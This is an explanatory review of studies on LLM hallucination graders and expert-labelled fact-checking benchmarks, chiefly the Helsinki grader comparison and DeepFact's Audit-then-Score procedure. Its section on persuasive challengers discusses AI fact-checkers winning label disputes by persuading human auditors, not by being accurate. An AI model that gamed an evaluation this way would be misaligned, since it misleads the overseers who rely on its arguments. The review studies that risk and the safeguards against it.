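The Helsinki team took 300 questions from three datasets: TriviaQA (general knowledge), HotpotQA (questions that need several steps) and TruthfulQA. Three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, answered all of them. One annotator labelled the 900 answers by the factual rule, starting with the reference and searching the web when the reference did not settle a claim. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of them. The two agreed on 90.3% of these, with a kappa of 0.81 (95% interval 0.73 to 0.88).

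Seven language models then graded the answers. Under one set of instructions, the reference rule, any claim that the reference did not support counted as a hallucination, and graders could not use outside knowledge. Under another, the factual rule, a claim missing from the reference counted as a hallucination only if it was false. The table gives each grader's kappa with the main annotator, first under the reference rule and then under the factual rule.

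| Grader | Llama-3-8B's answers | Gemma-2-9B's answers | Mistral-7B's answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 → 0.78 | 0.24 → 0.77 | 0.02 → 0.62 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.53 → 0.76 | 0.50 → 0.77 | 0.19 → 0.63 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.54 → 0.66 | 0.59 → 0.69 | 0.39 → 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 → 0.76 | 0.74 → 0.76 | 0.69 → 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.57 → 0.59 | 0.46 → 0.62 | 0.38 → 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 → 0.48 | 0.38 → 0.61 | 0.21 → 0.43 |
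| Llama-3-8B | 0.37 → 0.30 | 0.23 → 0.47 | 0.28 → 0.22 |

GPT-5.4's result on Mistral's answers is the most extreme. The annotator found hallucinations in 153 of the 300 answers. Under the reference rule, GPT-5.4 flagged all 153, but also 144 of the 147 that the annotator passed. The two agreed on 52% of the answers. Chance agreement is 0.51 × 0.99 + 0.49 × 0.01, or about 0.51, so kappa is only 0.02.

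These errors are systematic, so they can reverse a ranking of detectors. If researchers used GPT-5.4's labels as the gold standard, a detector that matched the human annotator perfectly would score 52%, while one that flagged every answer would score 99%.

GPT-5.4 followed its instructions, which were to flag anything the reference did not support. Claude Opus 4.7 received the same instructions but flagged only 28 of the 147 good answers, as if it were already applying something like the factual rule. Valjakka and colleagues do not identify the cause. A researcher who tested the wrong instructions only on Claude might not notice the problem.

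Some of the improvement was bound to happen because the annotator used the factual rule, which the second set of instructions restates. People who labelled by the reference rule might have agreed better with GPT-5.4's first set of labels. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that one rule is better, but it does show how much results for "hallucinations" can vary when a paper doesn't specify its rule.

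The second set of instructions was also longer and included a decision tree, which might have helped by itself. To check, the team gave GPT-5-mini a short and a structured version of each rule and compared its labels with the annotator's on all 900 answers:

| | Short instructions | Decision tree |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reference rule | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Factual rule | 0.71 | 0.74 |

Changing the rule raised kappa by at least 0.3 in both formats. Adding a decision tree made little difference to agreement under the factual rule but lowered it under the reference rule.

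Simpler automatic labels did no better. At its usual threshold, a natural language inference model flagged nearly every answer, and its kappa never exceeded 0.06. ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the reference, had a kappa between 0.35 and 0.47 even after the team tuned its threshold, and mostly missed hallucinations. Published detector studies have used ROUGE-L with cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.5, so their results depend on the choice of cut-off as well as on the detectors.

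### Removing the additions

If true additions cause the false alarms, removing them should make the false alarms disappear. The team had GPT-5.6 Sol cut each of the 140 answers that both annotators had passed down to the part that answered the question. It could delete words but not change or add any. People checked the shortened answers and rejected two. The other 138 averaged 16 words, down from 48.

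Using the reference rule, GPT-5-mini flagged 52.9% of the 138 original answers and 23.2% of the shortened ones. Shortening changed the verdict from "hallucination" to "correct" for 45 answers and from "correct" to "hallucination" for four. Additions therefore caused more than half of the false alarms, but 32 shortened answers were still wrongly flagged. Some shortened answers may have kept other additions, because they were checked only for whether they still contained the main answer.

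The team did not record how often the human annotators looked beyond the reference, so it is unclear how thoroughly they checked additions. For example, both annotators passed an answer about painted Greek and Roman statues that mentions a technique called "flesh-toning", which a quick search may neither confirm nor refute.

### How far the Helsinki results extend

The main comparisons use one annotator's labels rather than a consensus. A second annotator generally agreed with the first, but kappa between them was only 0.69 on TruthfulQA. When a grader reaches 0.78 against one annotator, some of the remaining disagreement may come from the annotator's mistakes.

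A length limit cut off 258 of the 900 answers mid-text. All the answers came from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which make more errors than current leading models. With better models, more of the additions would be true, so the reference rule would probably produce even more false alarms, though the study did not test this.

Under the factual rule, the three best graders also disagreed with the annotator more often on longer answers. They disagreed on 4% to 5% of answers with up to 32 tokens and on 18% to 19% of complete answers with at least 96 tokens. Those longer answers are still only a paragraph, so the kappas above are weak evidence of how reliably graders judge the much longer answers in LongFact.

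A clear rule also doesn't help every grader. Under the factual instructions, Llama-3-8B missed 117 of the 153 hallucinations in Mistral's answers. Yet in a preliminary test, all seven graders, including Llama-3-8B, got all six simple cases right, one of which was a correct answer with a true addition, so a few simple cases are a poor way to choose a grader.

### Testing graders with planted errors

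Planting errors in correct answers is a way to test graders without new human labels. *Can We Trust the Judges?* does this with 100 paragraph-length answers from Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. A language model paraphrased each answer, then produced four versions with progressively more errors. In a paragraph about American independence, the model first changed 4 July 1776 to 5 August 1776, and by the last version it had replaced British rule with Spanish rule.

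Six open language models compared each version with the reference and gave it a score from 1 to 5. Kendall's tau between the score and the level of error ranged from −0.70 to −0.86, where −1 would be a perfect grader. RAGAS, a tool that splits both texts into claims and measures how many match, reached −0.95 using GPT-4o-mini. The experiments first appeared in a 2025 workshop paper, and the largest open grader was Llama 3.3 70B, so the results are a poor guide to how current models would rank.

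The design also suits RAGAS. Each level alters another group of facts, and RAGAS counts matching facts, so its score should fall steadily. The scores of a grader that gives more weight to important facts might reasonably follow a different pattern. For example, when the question is who breaks a tie in the US Senate, the first versions change an article number, a date and a vote count, but still correctly name the vice president. A grader that checks whether the question has been answered should score these versions only slightly lower.

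To check the planted errors, a human expert wrote competing versions at each level for 20 questions, and two evaluators compared them with the model's versions without knowing which was which. The evaluators directly contradicted each other on only two of 80 pairs and mostly found both versions acceptable. But they gave the same verdict on only about half the pairs, with a kappa of 0.11. These results are weak evidence that each level contains the intended amount of error.

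A larger gap is that the test only checks whether a grader detects false claims. No version adds true information missing from the reference. A grader using the reference rule could therefore rank every version correctly and still reject almost every correct answer that says more than the reference, as GPT-5.4 did with Mistral's. The paper leaves changes that preserve the facts for future work. It also cites research in which adding empty phrases such as "the document discusses" raised the scores that specialised checkers gave.

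A fuller test would include planted errors, to count how many the grader misses, and added true statements, to count how many it wrongly flags. Claims with known answers can also test people, including the experts who supply gold labels.

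## DeepFact: expert labels that can be challenged and revised

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) wanted a benchmark for fact-checkers that work on deep research reports, which are long documents that an AI system writes after searching the web and reading many sources. The team, from Duke University, Amazon and Boston University, first tested whether specialists could reliably label claims from these reports. On claims with known answers in their own fields, the specialists were right only 60.8% of the time.

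### Why research reports are hard to label

A sentence in a research report may combine findings from several papers, depend on an earlier paragraph for its meaning, or make a comparison that no single source makes. The labeller has to judge whether the wider literature supports the sentence, not just whether the cited paper does, because that paper may be outdated or disputed.

In a pilot, Huang and colleagues found that a report could contain hundreds of claims and that checking one hard claim could take hours. Annotators lost focus over long sessions. Even a small mismatch in expertise slowed the work and caused more mistakes, for example when a specialist in training language models by reinforcement learning checked a report on retrieval-augmented generation. Second annotators from slightly different specialities often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the labels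 more accurate.

The team therefore measured reliability with the known-answer claims, which it calls "micro-golds", rather than relying on kappa between several experts per report. Experts can also disagree on less specialised material. In *NewsBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI news reporting, experts checking claims had an agreement of only 0.39 on alpha, a measure similar to kappa. Senior experts then settled the gold labels.

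### The specialists and the planted errors

Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each had published as first author in their field and reviewed papers for it. The team chose current students because more senior researchers in the pilot were often less attentive to fine details. The paper doesn't give the number of specialists, but the test set has 15 reports and each specialist checked three, which implies five people.

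Each specialist wrote six research questions. Three systems, from OpenAI, Google and an open-source project, produced two reports each, and the specialist picked the report from each system that they felt most confident checking. The team sampled about 40 claims from each chosen report, favouring claims that were central to its argument or that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful.

A claim here is a whole sentence, which the specialist labels "supported", "inconclusive" or "contradictory". One wrong detail makes the whole sentence contradictory.

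The known-answer claims made up about a quarter of the items. To create unsupported ones, the team altered real sentences from the reports, so it only had to confirm that each change had introduced an error. These are three of the paper's examples:

| Stage of research | Original sentence | Altered sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting sources | Credits two findings about resistance genes to two papers | Swaps the papers |
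| Analysing them | About one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells | One in every 300 cells |
| Generalising | Grit was among the factors associated with better listening scores | Grit was the primary factor |

For the supported statements, the team chose narrow ones with a citation. A language model and then a person checked that the cited source backed them. The specialists knew that the work contained hidden tests and that they had to pass these to receive full pay, which averaged about $30 an hour.

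### What the 60.8% measures

The team aimed for four unsupported known-answer claims for every supported one. Of the 143 known-answer claims in the final test set, 120 contain planted errors. Someone who answered "unsupported" every time would score 84%, far higher than the specialists scored.

That comparison depends on counting both "inconclusive" and "contradictory" as "unsupported". Huang and colleagues merge the two labels when they score fact-checkers but don't say whether they did the same for the specialists. They probably did, because they describe the known-answer claims only as supported or unsupported. If they didn't, and a planted error had to be labelled "contradictory", the specialists may have lost some marks for the milder mistake of labelling it "inconclusive".

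Under two-way scoring, 60.8% is 87 correct verdicts out of 143. The paper doesn't divide these between planted errors and true claims. If the specialists accepted all 23 true claims, they caught only 64 of the 120 errors. Even if they rejected every true claim, which is implausible, they caught only 87 errors and missed 33. Specialists with money at stake therefore missed at least a quarter of the planted errors, so the lopsided mix of claims does not account for the result.

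The error rate in the experts' ordinary labels may not have been 39%. Among the test claims without planted errors, 27.0% were unsupported in the final labels. The table shows three ways to reach 87 correct verdicts and the accuracy each would imply for claims with that more natural mix.

| Planted errors caught | True claims accepted | Implied accuracy on the natural mix |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 64 of 120 | 23 of 23 | 87% |
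| 69 of 120 | 18 of 23 | 73% |
| 73 of 120 | 14 of 23 | 61% |

These figures also depend on the assumption that planted errors are as hard to catch as natural ones. A swapped citation may be harder to notice than a mistake about the science, while the narrow true claims should be easier to confirm than most sentences in a report. With only 143 claims, the 95% interval is about 53% to 69% if the claims are treated as independent, and the real uncertainty is larger because so few people did the labelling.

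Limited time probably also hurt the specialists' results. The benchmark took over 400 hours to build and has 944 claims, including 323 from computer-science reports that the team's own annotators labelled. That averages about 25 minutes per claim across all rounds, while a hard claim can take hours. The specialists might have done much better with unlimited time, but few benchmark builders could pay for that.

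### One disputed label, step by step

Huang and colleagues propose an alternative to fixed labels called Audit-then-Score, in which a fact-checker can challenge a label before being scored against it.

One report in the benchmark, called DeepFact-Bench, states that the developers of a research agent tested it on "multi-hop" question sets, including Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The developers did use all three, but most Natural Questions items take only one step to answer, so the benchmark labels the sentence "contradictory". Suppose that the first expert had checked the list of datasets, overlooked the word "multi-hop" and chosen "supported". The procedure would then run as follows:

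1. A fact-checker judges every claim in the benchmark and returns "contradictory" for this one.
2. Because its verdict differs from the label, it submits its reasoning and evidence that Natural Questions is a single-step set.
3. An auditor compares this with the expert's written reason, which covers the datasets but not the word "multi-hop", and accepts the challenge.
4. The label changes to "contradictory", and the new reason replaces the old one in the next version of the benchmark.
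5. Only then does the team score the fact-checker, which gets the point.

A fixed benchmark would have marked the fact-checker wrong in that case, even though it was right. In the paper's actual example, the fact-checker, the team's own DeepFact-Eval, missed the word and called the sentence "supported" because all three datasets appear in the source. An auditor has no reason to change the label based on that argument.

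In an article for Amazon, *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, the team explains why auditing should be easier than labelling. An expert labelling from scratch has to find evidence, interpret it and reach a verdict, while an auditor can concentrate on comparing two cases that are already written out.

Someone still has to make that comparison, because challenges are often wrong. This was the case in the cybersecurity audit *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, where an automatic verifier also could not settle 9.1% of the disputes. Audit-then-Score has no separate outcome for an unsettled dispute, so the old label stands unless the auditor finds the challenge stronger.

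### Four rounds of labelling

The specialists first labelled the claims alone, then audited three increasingly strong challenger systems. The team told the specialists that both they and the systems had made mistakes in their verdicts, but not how good each system was. The first system, SmolAgents, is a general-purpose agent that can search and read websites.

| Round | Challenger | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Accuracy on known-answer claims |
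|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | None | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

The final accuracy of 90.9% corresponds to 130 correct verdicts, which means the specialists identified at least 107 of the 120 planted errors, compared with at most 87 at the start. Auditing therefore improved their detection of errors, however the correct verdicts were split between true and false claims.

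The paper also reports how often the specialists changed their verdicts when they disagreed with SmolAgents, and these figures match the first audit. They disagreed on 63 of the 143 known-answer claims. SmolAgents was right on 40 of these, and the specialists switched to its verdict on 32. The specialists were right on the other 23 and kept their verdict on 19 of them. If they had adopted all of SmolAgents' verdicts, their accuracy would have been 72.7% instead of 80.4%. This is good evidence that they weighed the arguments and did not just defer.

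The specialists and SmolAgents were both wrong on another 16 claims. No dispute arose, so the audit corrected none of them. A later challenger can reopen such a claim only if it does not make the same mistake.

The experiment is weaker evidence for the team's broader conclusion that experts are better auditors than labellers. The same people returned to the same claims with more evidence each time, and no comparison group rechecked the claims without a system's help. The gain could therefore come from the extra time, the new evidence or the easier task of comparing two arguments. For benchmark builders, the cause matters less than the better labels, which took about 50% more time than the original labelling.

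Auditing every dispute may not be necessary. When Huang and colleagues replayed the data with a random three-quarters of disputes audited in each round, accuracy still reached 89.5%, but it reached only 76.2% with a quarter audited.

### Replacing the human auditor

The team also used the three challengers as auditors. Each first judged the known-answer claims on its own, then chose between its verdict and another system's wherever the two differed. In every pairing, the audited verdicts were more accurate than the original ones. A weaker system auditing a stronger one did about as well as the reverse. Huang and colleagues conclude that an auditor is limited mainly by the evidence it is given, so further progress depends on fact-checkers that find more evidence.

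The three systems are not very independent, however. Two are versions of DeepFact-Eval and two run on GPT-4.1, so they may make the same mistakes and fail to catch them when auditing one another. The trial also used only claims with known answers, so it doesn't show how well an automatic auditor handles the more debatable sentences in real reports.

In another trial, a label changed only if a specialist and an automatic auditor both accepted the challenge. This raised accuracy from about 86% to 88% in round 2 but lowered it from 90.9% to 90.2% in round 3. The automatic auditor blocked some good corrections as well as bad ones.

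### Scores on the revised labels

DeepFact-Eval reads the whole report to work out what a claim means, then plans several searches. It summarises the documents it finds and asks follow-up questions about details the summaries leave out. If the evidence is still insufficient, it can search once more before giving a verdict and reasons.

The table compares it with other fact-checkers on the 621 test claims. All of them use GPT-4.1. FIRE keeps searching until its confidence is high enough, and GPT-Researcher is a report-writing tool that the team adapted to check claims. Always answering "supported" would score about 59%.

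| Fact-checker | Accuracy | Share of supported claims recognised | Cost per claim |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% | Negligible |
| Factcheck-GPT | 55.0% | 51.2% | Negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | Negligible |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58.3% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89.0% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | $1.16 |

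SAFE and the other low-cost tools rejected many true sentences, partly because short search extracts seldom contain everything a research sentence asserts. The scoring made this worse, because the tools checked the small claims in each sentence one by one, and the sentence failed if any claim failed. If its mistakes were independent, a tool that correctly confirms 85% of true claims would pass only 44% of true sentences with five claims (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44). GPT-Researcher had the opposite fault and accepted about three-quarters of the unsupported sentences.

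DeepFact-Eval's lead is hard to interpret because it had helped to revise the labels in two of the three audits. Of its rivals, only SmolAgents, which scored 68.8%, had a chance to contest labels. To save money, the team runs an audit only if a challenger beats the current benchmark on the known-answer claims. But a system that is weaker overall can still be right about a particular claim. SmolAgents corrected 32 of the specialists' verdicts, although it was wrong on 39 of the 143 claims.

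The published totals allow a rough estimate of how much the audits could change a score. The GPT-5 version of DeepFact-Eval scored 87.2% on the final labels, so it disagreed with about 79 labels. If the 182 claims that needed expert work in round 3 were the ones it disputed, its score before that audit would have been about 71%, and experts would then have ruled in its favour roughly 100 times. The real change was probably smaller, since some disputes may have been between "inconclusive" and "contradictory", which the final scoring treats as the same.

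Many of those rulings may have been correct. DeepFact-Eval's first place is more certain than the size of its lead, because no rival outperformed it on the known-answer claims either, and challenges cannot change those answers.

### Transfer to older datasets

Huang and colleagues also ran DeepFact-Eval on three older datasets, then re-examined claims on which it disagreed with the labels.

| Dataset | Claims tested | Agreement with original labels | Estimated accuracy after review |
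|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 188 | 84.6% | 94.7% |
| Factcheck-Bench | 200 | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| ExpertQA (answers to experts' questions) | 200 | 55.0% | Not reported |

The higher SciFact figure depends on generous assumptions. Of the 29 disagreements, the team counted 12 as correct for DeepFact-Eval because the dataset's evidence did not justify its label, though a label with poor evidence can still be right. Experts could settle ten of the other 17 and sided with the system on four. The team applied that 40% rate to all 17, but ten cases is a very small sample.

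DeepFact-Eval disagreed with almost half the labels in ExpertQA. Experts judged 30 of the disputed claims without seeing the original label or the system's verdict, and they agreed with the system on 28. This suggests serious problems in the ExpertQA labels, though the experts could use search engines and language models, which may make some of the same mistakes as DeepFact-Eval.

The DeepFact team reviewed the 36 disagreements between DeepFact-Eval and Factcheck-Bench's labels and attributed 32 to label noise. In one case, the dataset was clearly wrong to mark as false a claim that computing with an abacus doesn't need much energy. Another case was the claim that "Lawson was first established in 1975", which is right for the Japanese company. DeepFact-Eval rejected it because the brand goes back to an American dairy store in 1939, and the reviewers agreed. Counting all 32 as correct would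 give 98%, but the paper reports 93.0%, so it is unclear how the team treated the ambiguous cases.

As with ClearFacts, the team reviewed only disagreements, so the review could raise the system's score but not lower it.

### Persuasive challengers

If a fact-checker can argue for changing the labels, it may gain points by being persuasive instead of accurate. Other experiments suggest this risk is real. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checking AI answers relied more on the AI when they saw a language model's explanation, which led them to miss errors. They relied on it less when they saw retrieved passages instead. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones.

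Explanations can also help people recover from wrong AI advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with AI advice. When the advice was wrong, people who saw only the AI's answer recovered 27.5% of the time. With a language model's explanation, they recovered 47.5% of the time, which is still less than half.

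The specialists in DeepFact rejected 19 of 23 wrong challenges, or 83%. They knew the subject and had reached their own verdict before seeing the system's, which may have helped. These advantages could matter less in later rounds, when the label being challenged may come from an earlier system's argument. The paper breaks down these decisions only once, so it doesn't show whether the specialists rejected wrong challenges from DeepFact-Eval as often.

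The team's main safeguard is to keep measuring accuracy on known-answer claims. This would expose a challenger that persuaded experts to accept planted errors, but it is much less sensitive to true claims that experts wrongly reject, because the known-answer set contains only 23 true claims. Adding more would make the check stronger. If a challenger persuaded experts to reject 10% of all true claims, accuracy on the known-answer set would fall by only about 1.6 percentage points, while about 37 labels in the test set, or 6% of the total, would be wrong.

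The known-answer claims also need replacing. After the audits, the team showed the specialists these claims and explained how it had made them. The specialists confirmed 99.3% of the answers, which helps to validate the set, but they can no longer take the test blind.

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a similar way to monitor human raters, which mixes unannounced jobs with known answers into their ordinary work. It also describes a separate, fixed set of expert-aligned examples used to test each new release of an automatic grader. DeepFact-Bench would have a similar check if it included a set of ordinary report claims that challengers could not alter.

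### Versions and change logs

Revising labels can also change a fact-checker's score when the fact-checker itself has not changed. Huang and colleagues therefore number each version of the benchmark and want researchers to state which one they used with every result. The July 2026 version of the paper describes its main results as scores on a "frozen" release. To compare systems over time, researchers can use one frozen version or re-score saved verdicts against a newer one. This largely solves the problem, and with less work than for a benchmark like IRB, because the claims stay the same and nobody has to rerun the old systems.

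The team also promises a log of accepted changes. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which corrects a benchmark for identifying the meanings of words, shows how detailed such a log can be. Its log records who inspected which items, what each reviewer chose and how they resolved disagreements. A similar log for DeepFact-Bench would let outsiders count and re-examine the revisions that favoured DeepFact-Eval. A persuasive but wrong argument could still change a label, but the log would make the mistake easier to find.

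For future updates, Huang and colleagues plan to rely mainly on automatic auditors and bring experts back once the accumulated changes exceed 5% of the labels. This limits how far the benchmark can drift towards one system's tendencies before a person checks it. But if the experts see only the arguments that earlier systems produced, they may repeat those systems' mistakes.

About a month after the original audits, the same specialists judged ordinary claims again and gave the same verdict 92.7% of the time. Because they were the same people and could see all the systems' verdicts and reasons, this agreement measures their consistency more than the labels' objectivity.
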